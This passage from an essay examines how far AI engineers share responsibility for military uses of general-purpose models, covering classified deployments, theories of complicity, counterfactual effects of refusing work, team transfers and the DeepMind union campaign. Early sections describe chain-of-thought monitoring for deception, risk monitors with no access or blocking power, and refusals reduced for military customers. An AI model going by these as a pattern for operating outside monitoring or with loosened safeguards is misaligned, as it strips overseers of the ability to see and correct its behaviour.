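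Turner argues that the phrase does not imply such supervision on a classified network. He guesses that Google delivers servers to a secure military data centre and that military software then sends requests to them. The military would still be using an API, but nothing would go back to Google, so Google would not see the requests.

Turner infers this layout from how classified networks operate and presents it as a guess, though it seems a good one. Google's air-gapped appliance already runs Gemini without an outside connection, and the District Court described a similar separation at Anthropic, whose role in deployment ended when it supplied the model to the Pentagon or a contractor. Anthropic could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down afterwards. Claude Gov came with a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could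 not block anything. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene.

In chain-of-thought monitoring, people or programs read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers and look for signs of deception. Turner expects that military data centres will not, by default, have staff trained to do this. He is speculating about how the armed forces will organise themselves, and they could hire such people. Until they do, researchers who build these monitors at Google may contribute little to the classified version, even though the model they study is running there.

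OpenAI, by contrast, says it supplies its models for classified work only through the cloud, keeps control of the safeguards around them, and can run and update classifiers, which are programs that sort requests or answers by risk. It says cleared OpenAI engineers and safety researchers take part, and that all this lets it check for itself whether the Pentagon is respecting the contract's limits. If this account is accurate, the people who build OpenAI's filters contribute to the classified version much as they do to ChatGPT. But the account is OpenAI's own, published the day after the agreement to defend the agreement against critics. OpenAI also says in it that other companies have reduced their safeguards and rely mainly on usage policies. That fits what the court found about Claude Gov, whose remaining bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare were purely contractual.

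### How evaluation work gets in

Evaluation can shape a model by helping developers choose between training runs. Developers usually train several candidates with different data or settings, score them on the same tests and continue with the best. EdgeRunner chose among more than forty training runs this way. Whoever wrote the tests helped decide which weights became the product, and every version of a general-purpose model carries the results of many such choices.

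Evaluators also find faults that other people then fix. Suppose a tester notices that a model loses track of who said what in long transcripts. The post-training team adds examples of long conversations, and the next model does better. The tester helped improve it, much as the people who wrote the examples did, and the improvement helps with transcripts of intercepted phone calls as well as board meetings. Customers can contribute in the same way. Anthropic says it built Claude Gov based on direct feedback from government agencies.

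Testers differ on what they count as a fault. FitzGerald and colleagues counted refusals as faults, and they built their benchmark with Inspect, a library of testing software from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which studies the dangers of AI. The programmers who wrote Inspect presumably didn't have this use in mind. But evaluation tools are as general as the models, and anyone can use published tools to make a model refuse less as well as to make it more cautious.

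Other tests are used only to decide whether to release a model, and they can stop or delay the release. If a company tests whether its new model gives dangerous help with biological weapons and the model passes, the company releases the same weights it would have released without the test, so the test adds nothing to what the model can do. The Pentagon runs tests of this kind itself. Before it approved a new Claude model, the department and cloud providers tested the model's security and compared its answers to realistic prompts with baselines and human answers. The District Court found that Anthropic neither performed nor supervised these evaluations and only responded to feedback and requests.

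The two kinds of test are hard to separate in practice because companies rarely scrap a model that fails. They usually retrain it or add a filter, then test it again. A tester can tell which kind of work she does by looking at what happened the last few times a model failed her tests. She has been improving the model if the training team changed it each time, but not if her report only delayed the launch. Even then, she may have been necessary, since a company that requires a safety test before every release can't release anything without testers.

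Safety work at OpenAI first delayed a military use and then helped make it possible. The company says it initially stayed out of classified deployment because it did not feel its safeguards were ready, and that it worked hard to get them ready. The people who did that work may have made the classified version safer, but by the company's own account they also removed an obstacle to the contract.

Finally, evaluation gives buyers evidence. Anthropic told national security customers that Claude Gov had gone through the same safety testing as its other models, which made the testing a selling point as well as a precaution. Evidence can also support limits on use. In a January 2026 email, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that his proposed restrictions came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". The company held that Claude was not reliable enough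 for lethal autonomous warfare and said in its complaint that it had never trained or tested the model for that use. The Pentagon rejected the restrictions.

### Which work reaches the armed forces

A military version is more likely to keep the parts of alignment work that make a model useful than the parts that restrain it. The table gives a rough verdict for each kind of work and the main condition that verdict depends on.

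| Kind of work | How much reaches a military version | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following and tool use | Nearly all | The developer starts from weights that have had post-training |
| Honesty and calibration | Probably most | Later training doesn't reward guessing |
| Refusals | All by default, part once a developer reduces them for the customer | What the customer asks for and the company accepts |
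| Filters | Anything from all to none | Who controls them after delivery |
| Monitoring by the company's staff | Hardly any on an isolated network | Whether cleared staff can see the results |
| Tests that guide training | Nearly all, through the weights | The version keeps the behaviour that the test improved |
| Tests that only clear a release | None in the model itself | Whether the release depended on the test |

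Few researchers do only one kind of work for long. Someone who trains refusals may be working on tool use a few months later. A single batch of training examples can also teach a model both to decline one part of a complicated instruction and to follow the rest. A military version that drops the refusals may well keep what those examples taught the model about following instructions.

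## How much responsibility a contributor carries

An engineer may accept that her work is in the military version of a model and still deny that she shares responsibility for what soldiers do with it. People often contribute innocently to other people's wrongs. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *Bioethics in Brief* (2022) gives the example of a bus driver who can be fairly sure that some of his passengers are on their way to do harm. Nobody blames him for driving them. To get from contribution to responsibility, the argument needs a theory of complicity, which is responsibility for a wrong someone else commits.

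### Taking part and contributing

Kutz (2000) observes in *Complicity* that many of the worst modern harms come from what large groups do together. Usually no single member makes a difference, so if people answer only for the difference they make, nobody answers for the harm. Kutz therefore argues that people who intentionally participate in a wrong are accountable for it "independently of the actual difference [they] make". Participating means intending to do one's part in something the group does. For example, if one friend buys the wine and another buys the cheese, both can say "we had a picnic".

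Two of Kutz's cases, both retold in Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), resemble the position of people who build general-purpose models. In the first, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe they go into land mines as well as consumer products. Kutz holds him complicit because he keeps working with the company, even if he doubts its aims. In the second, a pacifist called Miriam works in a university laboratory on a Defense Department-funded technology that will probably end up in weapons. She says she only works in the lab, but Kutz answers that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

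That answer is less effective against someone who trains Gemini. Google would presumably build such a model even if it had only civilian customers, so the work has a purpose without military ones. The engineer with the control modules is a better comparison, because his product also has civilian buyers.

Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on what people can believe about themselves, since some are very good at self-deception. She would ask whether a person's description of her job is coherent, given the rules and aims of the organisation she works for. She developed this test for an extreme case, a judge in the SS, but it is useful for ordinary employers too. An alignment researcher at Google might say that her job is to make sure Gemini never helps to kill anyone. That description is hard to reconcile with a contract that requires Google to adjust its filters when the government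 asks. A colleague who says he builds a tool for every lawful customer gives a description that fits the contract, but it implies that he works for the military too.

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, think that Kutz demands too much. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop, and they hold that contributing from outside is enough for complicity. They set three conditions:

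1. The person's contribution is neither involuntary nor accidental.
2. She knows that she is contributing, or is to blame for not knowing.
3. She knows that what the other person does is wrong, or is to blame for not knowing.

A contributor can be complicit in a wrong without wanting it to happen, so an engineer who dislikes the Pentagon contract can still be complicit in what the Pentagon does under it. But meeting the conditions for complicity means only that she has to justify her contribution, and she may be able to.

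### Grading a contribution

How much blame follows, before counting any good reasons she had, depends in Lepora and Goodin's account on four things:

blame = f(badness of the wrong, responsibility for the act, size of the contribution, shared purpose)

They judge the size of a contribution partly by its centrality. List every way in which the wrong could come about, and weight each by its probability. Then

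centrality = probability of the ways that need this person's act ÷ probability of all the ways

Any one engineer's centrality to the Pentagon's use of language models as a whole is close to zero, because the department has several suppliers, each with a large staff. An engineer's centrality may be much higher for something narrower, such as whether one company's model can read long documents this year.

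Lepora and Goodin also consider proximity, which depends on how many choices and chance events lie between the act and the wrong. After an engineer cleans a batch of training text, her company must release the model, the Pentagon must approve it, someone must connect it to a targeting system, an analyst must rely on it, and a commander must give an order. Any of them could act differently. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, gives a similar reason for judging people further back in the chain less harshly: their acts are less likely to end in a wrong.

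Responsibility also depends on a contributor's part in planning. Lepora and Goodin compare a scientist who helps to draw up the plan for a nuclear bomb with one who does a technical job to someone else's specification. They call both complicit, but in very different roles. At an AI company, the planners are the people who negotiate with the Pentagon. A contributor can also carry more responsibility when her contribution is irreversible. This counts against the engineer, who cannot remove her work from a model that already runs on a classified network.

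Catholic theologians have graded such links for centuries. They usually call cooperation with a wrong formal if the helper shares the wrongdoer's intention, and material if she doesn't. They regard formal cooperation as always wrong, but material cooperation can be acceptable, especially when it is remote rather than proximate. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre measures remoteness "in terms of process", so an arms supplier on another continent can be close to a war.

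According to Flannery's *Avoiding illicit connection with evil* (2021), Alphonsus Liguori, the eighteenth-century theologian whom the Church often cites on cooperation with wrongdoing, distinguished formal from material cooperation differently. He held that formal cooperation contributes to the other person's bad will, and material cooperation only to the bad action. In his view, a servant who carries his master's love letters to a mistress cooperates formally even if he does it out of fear. Flannery explains this by asking whether the helper's act makes sense independently of the wrong. He admits that Alphonsus was inconsistent, since Alphonsus also thought that holding a ladder for a thief could be harmless in itself.

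These two definitions classify some cases differently. Suppose OpenAI sends an engineer to a combatant command against his wishes, and he fine-tunes a model to pick targets for strikes he thinks are unjust. On the usual definition his cooperation is material, because he doesn't share the commander's intention. Alphonsus would probably have called it formal, because the work has no purpose apart from the strikes. Pretraining is material cooperation on either definition, because a model that reads long documents well is also useful to a hospital. For material cooperation, Alphonsus required a reason proportionate to the gravity of the wrong and the closeness of the help. A salary is a weaker reason for someone who could easily find another job.

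### Many hands, and what they know

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls the difficulty of finding a responsible person in a large organisation "the problem of many hands". He would hold people responsible if their actions helped cause the outcome and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He also recommends describing outcomes narrowly. It may be impossible to say who is responsible for "military AI", but it is easier to say who approved a particular model without a particular test.

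Contributors do not divide a fixed amount of responsibility among themselves, although each member of a larger team may contribute less. Lepora and Goodin discuss a firing squad in which four marksmen hit the victim's heart at the same moment. A fifth marksman would not make the other four less guilty. This casts doubt on an assumption in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simple model of how military AI projects let everyone disclaim control. The model gives each of n actors 1/n of a fixed total, so each member of a team of 1,000 would carry a thousandth of the responsibility.

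Ignorance is a better excuse, within limits. Lepora and Goodin hold people responsible for what they "could and should have known". Thompson adds that an executive doesn't need to foresee a subordinate's exact mistake to be responsible for it, as long as mistakes of that kind were probable. Early in 2026, many DeepMind researchers could honestly have said that they knew of no classified deal. That became much harder to say after the War Department published its list of suppliers in May. Nobody outside the classified network can find out whether Gemini helped to choose a particular target. A Gemini engineer is therefore answerable for helping with the kinds of use she could foresee, but hardly for a strike she couldn't have known about. Thompson rejects deliberate ignorance as an excuse, so choosing not to read about the contract doesn't help her.

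Thompson also assigns responsibility to people who have the knowledge and power to change how an organisation works but fail to do so. By this standard, the executives who gave up Google's veto bear more responsibility than anyone who trained the model.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

In *Against Utilitarianism*, Williams describes George, an unemployed chemist in poor health with small children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to another young chemist, who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, would tell George to accept. Williams objects that this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions.

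Thompson points out that if this excuse works for George, it also works for the chemist who would replace him, and for that chemist's replacement, so nobody would be responsible for the weapons. He would count an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no one else been available to do the job. This is a good reply about blame, but it doesn't settle what George should do. George might be responsible for every weapon he helps to make, and the world might still end up with fewer weapons because he took the job instead of the zealous chemist.

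Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, cares mainly about results, and he thinks people who use the excuse in his title often misjudge them. A scientist who declines weapons work can look for something more useful to do, whereas the person who replaces him was probably not choosing jobs by their usefulness. A refusal on principle may also slightly change what colleagues think of such work. A scientist who takes the job and secretly works slowly has to keep up a lie for years, and the dishonesty may be hard to confine to the laboratory. Glover admits that these effects don't always decide the matter. The results may favour taking the job for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers.

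Williams doubts that anyone would follow George's example, because George is too little known. Glover's assumption is more realistic at a company like Google, where the resignations of two researchers made the news.

Some people would refuse even if they were sure that it changed nothing. Glover names this attitude after Solzhenitsyn, who said that the lie might come into the world and even dominate it, "but not through me". Glover objects that other people may suffer for the sake of one person's integrity. If George's replacement produces more weapons, their victims gain nothing from George's refusal. Williams would reply that someone who treats his deepest moral feelings as just one more consideration to weigh has already lost his integrity. Glover doesn't accept this, since a person can examine a strong feeling and decide that it was exaggerated. Their disagreement matters most to people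 who are easy to replace, because their refusal has the least effect.

The counterfactual effect, meaning the difference a person makes once replacements are counted, is easy to work out in a simplified case. Suppose an engineer's work brings a model's release forward by one day, and there is an 80% chance that a replacement would have done the same work equally well. Then

expected difference = (1 − 0.8) × 1 day = 0.2 days

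The result depends heavily on how good the replacement is. If he would have brought the release forward by only 0.7 days, her expected effect is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 days, more than twice as much. If he would have brought it forward by 1.25 days, her expected effect is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0. If he were any faster than that, the company would release the model sooner without her, as in George's case. If the replacement leaves a job at another of the Pentagon's suppliers, her refusal slows that company a little instead.

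Everyone gets the model 0.2 days sooner, including doctors and accountants. To work out the net harm from this figure, the contributor would have to estimate what the armed forces do with the model in that time and subtract the good the model does.

### When one contribution seems to change nothing

An engineer may doubt that even a whole day matters, given that the Pentagon tests a model for months before using it. Kagan (2011) describes the general puzzle: the results are bad if enough people do something, yet it seems to make no difference whether any one of them does it. The usual reply is to multiply the chance of making a difference by its size. If one contribution in 1,000 tips a threshold, and crossing it matters 1,000 units, then

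expected effect = 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1 unit

Most contributors change nothing, but none of them can tell in advance whether hers will be the one that counts.

If the Pentagon accepted new models only every 90 days, finishing a model one day earlier would usually gain nothing, because it would wait for the next date anyway. But about one time in 90, the company would catch an earlier date, and the armed forces would get the model 90 days sooner. The expected gain is 1/90 × 90, or one day, the same as without fixed dates. With the 80% chance of a replacement, it falls to 0.2 days again.

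This calculation fails when people know where the threshold is. A voter who knows that her candidate will win by thousands also knows that her vote won't decide the election. Similarly, if the Pentagon would have bought even a clearly worse model, the chance that one improvement changed its decision may be closer to one in a million, which would reduce the expected effect to 0.001 units.

Most improvements to a model probably don't depend on a threshold, because they make it better by degrees. In another of Glover's examples, a hundred bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from each of the 100 plates. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that each act counts as its fraction of the total harm, not as zero. Similarly, an analyst using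 a model wouldn't notice one engineer's improvement, but she would notice the combined effect of a few hundred.

In a harder case from Bazargan-Forward, a villain openly collects money to hire an assassin, and hundreds of small donations bring in far more than he needs. No single donation was necessary, and some of the money may never be spent, yet the donors seem guilty of murder. Bazargan-Forward thinks that causation cannot explain this, and that people can become liable for what others do on their behalf. Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that complicity requires a causal contribution, which accomplices always make through the person who commits the wrong. An AI engineer can leave this dispute open because, unlike the donors, who paid for a killing, she has not asked the Pentagon to do anything on her behalf.

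### Taxpayers, chip designers and open-source authors

If contributing to a model makes people responsible for its military use, then paying taxes, designing a chip or publishing widely used code would seem to make them responsible for military uses too. Critics can say that an argument with this implication must be wrong.

Kutz would not find these consequences absurd. His own list of troubling links includes owning shares in a company that does business with a country that jails dissidents, and being a citizen of a nation that recklessly bombs another country's factories. Lepora and Goodin consider the charge that taxpayers are complicit in their governments' illegal wars, and reply that such links are not all morally equal. The better response to the objection is therefore to accept that the argument applies to these people and then ask how strongly. That depends on closeness, knowledge,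 specificity (how far the work serves the wrong in particular) and ease of avoidance.

Taxpayers carry little responsibility, because they pay under threat of prosecution, cannot choose what the money buys, and are many steps away from any weapon. A programmer who publishes open-source code is free not to, but she usually doesn't know who will use it and cannot withdraw it afterwards. The programmers behind the testing library Inspect are probably in this position. A programmer who adds a feature because a weapons maker asked for it carries more responsibility.

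Chip designers' responsibility is harder to judge. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre thinks that suppliers whose parts have civilian uses and are sold through third parties may find remote cooperation very hard to avoid. But Nvidia has signed its own agreement for classified networks, so its designers can know roughly as much as Google's engineers do. Their contribution is still less specific, because a chip does arithmetic for any program, while a language model processes a report and generates a suggested answer.

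This reply also weakens the argument against people who work on the base model, because pretraining is almost as general as chip design. The engineer bears more responsibility than a chip designer because her own company signed the contract and keeps supplying newer models under it, and because she could probably find another job. But these differences are of degree. She is still closer to the maker of dual-use parts than to an arms supplier, and far from the person who fine-tunes a model for targeting.

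### Whether the military use is wrong

A person can be complicit only in a wrong. Lepora and Goodin cite the United States lending ships to Britain for its war against Germany as an example of contributing to a war without joining it. Few people now think the shipbuilders needed an excuse.

Many people defend AI work for a democratic state on the grounds that the state has a duty to protect its citizens and allies, and cannot do this well if its enemies have better tools. Defenders of the any-lawful-use clause hold that the law should decide how such a state uses a model. If they are right, an engineer who helps to supply the model does something permissible or even admirable. Her work may also save civilians if better intelligence lets soldiers tell a weapons store from a school.

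Some go further and say that people with rare skills have a duty to help. Glover discusses a general argument of this kind from the philosopher David Lyons, that those who benefit from a common effort should do their share. Glover finds it plausible where dropping out makes the work harder for everyone else, as when several people push a car uphill. Defence seems to be such a case, since soldiers face more danger if skilled people stay away. But the argument leaves open what each person's share must be. Democracies have often excused conscientious objectors from fighting, and it would be odd to demand more of a programmer than of a conscript. The case that defence work is permissible is therefore much stronger than the case that it is a duty.

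Even the weaker case covers only justified uses, whereas the contracts cover every lawful use. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre discusses a company that sells arms to a government that often fights unjust wars. It thinks the government's record and the gravity of the harm would probably make the sales wrong, even though some of the arms may serve legitimate self-defence. An engineer therefore has to judge the particular government's record, and reasonable people disagree sharply about America's. Counting users won't settle the question, because a million travel forms do little to offset one unlawful strike.

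People with the same job can therefore reach opposite conclusions without disagreeing about the technology. A pacifist objects to anything that helps an army fight. Someone who has only pledged not to help build autonomous weapons may not object to a model that sorts intelligence reports for human analysts. According to Lepora and Goodin, a person who decides that the good outweighs the harm should still admit that she is contributing to the harm.

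### Four contributors

Suppose four people work for a company whose base model runs on a classified network under a contract that permits any lawful use, and some of the uses there are wrong. The data engineer chooses and cleans text for pretraining. The alignment researcher trains the model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. The evaluator tests new models and reports their faults. The fourth person builds a model that shares no weights or training data with the base model and forecasts demand on power grids. All four have read about the contract, none wants the wrongful uses, and all could find other work.

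| Contributor | What reaches the military version | Closeness | Knowledge | Specificity | Ease of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Nearly all of her work | Remote | The contract, but few of the uses | Very low | Must stop working on the base model |
| Alignment researcher | Instruction-following, perhaps not refusals | Remote, but close if she adjusts refusals for the customer | More, if the customer's requests reach her | Low, but high for such adjustments | Can decline the adjustments, but must leave the base model to stop contributing |
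| Evaluator | Improvements that others make from her reports | Remote, but close if she tests the military version | Much about what the model can do | Low, but high for military tests | Can decline military tests, but her general tests still help |
| Power-grid researcher | Nothing, unless the base model's team uses her code or methods | Very remote | The contract | None | Little to avoid |

The first three carry some responsibility, though not much in their usual work, and it can grow quickly. If a manager asks the alignment researcher to make the model answer more questions about targeting, and she agrees, her work that week is directly and specifically tied to that use. She may also be harder to replace than the others. If the chance of an equally good replacement were 30% rather than 80%, bringing a release forward by a day would have an expected effect of 0.7 days rather than 0.2.

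The theories disagree most about the power-grid researcher. Lepora and Goodin would hold her responsible for almost nothing, unless her code or the money she earns for the company helps the base model. Kutz may be stricter, since he held the engineer with the control modules complicit for continuing to work with his company. But that engineer's own modules went into the mines, while her forecasts go to electricity companies. Lepora and Goodin's answer is more convincing, because a rule that held her responsible would also hold the company's cooks responsible. Their answer would no longer excuse her if the Pentagon started using her model to find the weak points in another country's grid.

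## Declining an assignment or moving to another team

An engineer who thinks her work is too closely tied to military use can first decline a particular assignment or ask to join a different team. Either is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. Whether it ends her contribution depends on where her new work is used. Microsoft employees raised this problem almost four years before ChatGPT came out.

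### Microsoft's offer and the HoloLens letter

In October 2018 Microsoft was bidding for JEDI, a very large Pentagon cloud-computing contract. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, defended the bid in *Technology and the US military* (2018) and promised the armed forces the best technology the company creates. He accepted that some employees might not want to work on certain projects, and wrote that the company would support "talent mobility" if they wanted a different project or team "for whatever reason".

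The offer was fairly generous, since nobody had to prove a conscientious objection, but it didn't guarantee an objector another post. Smith said that Microsoft often had open jobs and that its HR team would help people look. Five weeks later he told a defence forum that the military would have "all the technology we create. Full stop", according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). If he meant that literally, an employee could move anywhere in the company and still be building something for the Pentagon.

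In November Microsoft won an Army contract worth about $480 million to adapt HoloLens, a headset that overlays digital images on what the wearer sees. The Army wanted the device to give soldiers "increased lethality". In February 2019 a group of employees wrote to Smith and to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, demanding that Microsoft cancel the contract. Gizmodo published the full letter and reported that more than 50 of the company's roughly 130,000 employees had signed it. Within days nearly 100 had signed, according to Opinio Juris' *Microsoft's Moral Abdication* (2019).

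The workers replied that Smith's offer overlooked how little staff knew about the uses of their work. Many engineers had contributed to HoloLens "before this contract even existed", believing that it would help architects, train surgeons or teach people the piano. Nobody had offered these engineers a military assignment that they could decline, and by the time one existed, they had already contributed their work.

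Microsoft could have solved the first problem by telling its staff more, but a transfer could not solve the second, because it changes only a person's future work. In its formal reply, quoted by GeekWire, the company referred the workers back to the October post.

Nadella said that Microsoft would not "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". Opinio Juris objected that nobody had asked Microsoft to withhold a finished product, since the company was developing something new for the Army. Adapting the HoloLens headset for soldiers was a separate job, so an engineer could refuse it. A company can supply a general-purpose model with far less adaptation, so its engineers have less to refuse. But the people who build such a model keep improving it after the contract is signed, so they can still stop contributing, whereas the early HoloLens engineers had already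 finished their work.

In April 2025 the Army approved the transfer of the headset contract to Anduril, and it doesn't intend to field any version of the headset, according to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office.

### Checking where the work goes

Someone who wants to avoid the HoloLens engineers' position can start by finding out where her team's work is used. Engineers usually record which data and code went into a training run so that they can repeat it. She can therefore ask her manager which models used the team's work in the last two releases, and which of those the company supplies to armed forces.

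A contributor needs to know only that a model built with her work goes to the military. She doesn't need to know how soldiers use it, and her employer may not know either, as more than 580 Google employees pointed out in a letter reported by The Next Web.

The contributor's next step is to ask for a move, preferably in writing. She should say which work she wants to stop, because a manager who hears only "no military projects" may well offer her a job on the base model those projects use. She should also agree on a date after which her old team will stop asking her for help.

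A contributor who moves to another team has to check whether her work still enters the base model. Besides data, code and tests, that work can include a reward model, a separate model trained to score answers. Post-training adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, so whoever builds the reward model helps decide how the main model behaves.

| What she produces | How it can enter the base model | What to check after the move |
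|---|---|---|
| Data | The base-model team trains on it | Whether the list of training data includes her new team's files |
| Code | Several teams share the same training software | Whether base-model runs use her changes |
| Reward models | They score the base model's answers during post-training | Which runs still use them |
| Tests | Engineers use the scores to choose between candidate models | Whether the base-model team looks at those scores |

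One test for all four is whether the next base model would be worse without the work she has produced since she moved. If so, she is still contributing to it, whatever her new job title is. Otherwise, she has stopped.

A reward model that a contributor built last year may go on scoring answers long after she moves to another team. She can ask the company to retire it, but her former colleagues probably rely on it and will want to keep it. Moving therefore stops only her new contributions, and her earlier work has less effect as other people replace it.

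### From a government team to pretraining

Suppose an engineer works on the team that installs her company's model on a classified network. She connects it to the customer's databases and fixes the faults that analysts report. She asks to leave the team, and her manager moves her to pretraining, where she filters text for the next base model.

She has ended the assignment, and her work is now much further from any military use and much less specific to it. That is what she wanted if she mainly objected to helping with targeting herself, but if she wanted to contribute nothing, she may be worse off than before. Her database connections served a single customer and had to be redone whenever the databases changed, but her filtered text goes into every version of the model, including the classified one, and the company will probably use it again for later models.

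Her counterfactual effect can go either way. Suppose her old colleagues cover for her so well that the classified installation slips by only two days. In pretraining she brings each release forward by 0.2 days, the figure from the earlier example with an 80% chance of an equally good replacement. If the company releases four models a year, then

time until the gain cancels the delay = 2 days ÷ (4 × 0.2 days a year) = 2.5 years

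After that, the armed forces are better off than if she had stayed where she was. But people who work on classified networks need security clearances, and if the installation had to wait 60 days for a cleared replacement, the same calculation gives 75 years. Someone who cares mainly about results should therefore ask how hard her old job is to fill before asking how general the new one is.

### From the base model to a scientific model

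Suppose a pretraining engineer joins a team that predicts protein shapes with a model trained from scratch on laboratory data. That model shares no weights with the base model, so nearly all of her new work stays out of the versions the Pentagon buys.

Some of her work may still reach the base model. Her team probably uses the company's common training software, and if she makes that software 5% faster, the next base model will train faster too. Data may matter more. Suppose the team writes 5,000 chemistry problems with checked answers to test its own methods. The base-model team would probably want them, because problems with known answers are useful for training a model to reason. If her team hands them over, she is contributing to the base model again. She could ask to keep them separate, but a manager may find that unreasonable when the same company owns both models.

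She should also check that the scientific model is separate from the base model. A "research assistant for chemists" may be the base model with a search tool and some fine-tuning, in which case her fault reports may go to the people who train the base model. Even if the scientific model is separate now, a military customer could start using it later.

Moving from the base model to a specialized team is probably the best option for someone who wants to stay at the company, but places are limited. A protein team, for example, may have room for a few engineers from the base model, but probably not for a few hundred. Those who move may have to learn a new field and give up some seniority.

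### The Google engineers who refused in 2018

Declining an assignment can have an effect even when it doesn't end a person's contribution. In the best-known example, a group of influential engineers in Google's cloud division, whom colleagues called the "Group of Nine", refused in early 2018 to build an "air gap", which physically separates one customer's computers from others on the network. Government agencies wanted it for sensitive data, and without it Google might have struggled to win parts of JEDI, according to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018).

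Bloomberg's anonymous sources, who were current and former employees, gave slightly different accounts of the result. One said Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, had told the engineers that the feature would be postponed. Another said the group had reduced the feature's scope. The employees also called the refusal a catalyst for the larger protests that led Google to let its Project Maven contract lapse.

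The engineers probably had more effect by influencing their colleagues than by withholding their skills. Bloomberg pointed out that the feature was not very difficult to build and Google could easily find other people to do it. Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* shows that Google eventually built the feature. Customers could run Gemini on it by May 2025, about seven years after the refusal. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that time Google would have needed anyway.

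The nine also had more leverage than most base-model engineers, because they refused to build a separate part that the customer was waiting for. A refusal can cause the most delay when the work is customised. If only three people at a company know how to change what a model refuses without damaging its other abilities, and two of them decline to do it for the Pentagon, the third will take longer or do it worse. An engineer who declines to join a government team but keeps improving the base model withholds much less.

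People disagree about how much power employees' skills give them. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind's London researchers are hard to replace and that the company is anxious to keep them. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Google employees who thought that cost-cutting and layoffs across the industry had weakened their position since 2018. Both may be right, since a few researchers have very rare skills that many good engineers lack.

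A person who refuses also shows managers that someone objects, and she avoids doing work she thinks is wrong, as George the chemist could have done by turning down the laboratory job. Refusing protects her integrity best if she objects to particular tasks rather than to any help for the armed forces.

### The DeepMind union and the right to refuse

An employee who declines an assignment usually depends on her manager's goodwill, but DeepMind's British staff want the right to decline. Their campaign began in February 2025, when Google's parent company dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report by WIRED.

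In spring 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind who voted backed a request for recognition. The union dates the vote to May, while Carroll (2026), in *Google AI Workers in UK Vote to Unionise Amid Deal With US Military*, puts it in April. Only union members took part, as Nolan noted, so the result is weak evidence of support among the staff as a whole. On 5 May the workers asked Google to recognise that union and another, Unite, as their representatives.

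On 19 May, DeepMind rejected its UK staff's move to unionise but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had declined to "bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday". A union official complained that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while DeepMind said that it had acted in good faith.

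On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the tribunal that can order an employer to recognise a union. *Statutory Recognition*, the official guide, describes the process. A panel first decides whether to accept the application, normally within ten working days, and at least 10% of the workers concerned must already be union members. If more than half are members, the committee can declare the union recognised without a ballot. Otherwise it can hold a ballot, which the unions win with a majority of those voting. With 1,000 eligible staff and a turnout of 50%, 251 votes would win. If the unions lost, they could not apply again for the same group for three years.

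The vote had not taken place when Steinhorn wrote about it on 1 December, and no date was public. She put the number of staff at 1,200, while WIRED reported roughly 1,000 in product-focused roles.

Winning the ballot would not give anyone a right to refuse an assignment. The committee can only make an employer bargain over pay, hours and holidays. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind argues that staff may not negotiate over which contracts or technologies they work on. DeepMind is right that the law cannot force it to discuss these, but employers can agree to bargain over more than the law requires, and the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 lists the allocation of work among the subjects of a collective agreement. A right to refuse would therefore need DeepMind's consent, which a recognised union might be better placed to win.

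### What a right to refuse could cover

DeepMind could most easily accept a right to decline projects with a named military customer. This would protect someone whom Google asked to work with the Pentagon, and it would cause the company little difficulty because it could usually send someone else. A wider right would also cover tasks on the shared model that a military customer has requested. This would help alignment researchers in particular, since Google has promised to help adjust Gemini's filters at the government's request.

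Neither version covers ordinary work on Gemini. The organisers told Steinhorn that they want to be able to withdraw from technology that may help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or carry out surveillance. Gemini might help with either, but it also helps children with homework, and DeepMind would surely deny that it fits that description. One employee quoted in Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* took a much stricter view, saying that even purely administrative use by the Israeli military makes what the employee calls genocide "cheaper, faster and more efficient".

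If all work on a general-purpose model contributes to its military uses, a right to refuse that contribution would amount to a right to a different job. DeepMind could offer ten objectors work on scientific models, but if 300 people in product-focused roles objected, it would have to create work for them or pay them to do nothing useful to the business. No company is likely to agree to that without a limit on numbers. The organisers seem to understand the difficulty, because they also demand that the American and Israeli militaries stop using Google's AI, which would leave far fewer people needing to refuse work.

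Any version would also have to address the HoloLens workers' complaint about lack of information, since an employee can't refuse to work for a customer she doesn't know about. The agreement could require managers to tell staff when a model they work on gains a new military customer, and to let them request a transfer then, even if they had accepted the work earlier.

### Legal protection

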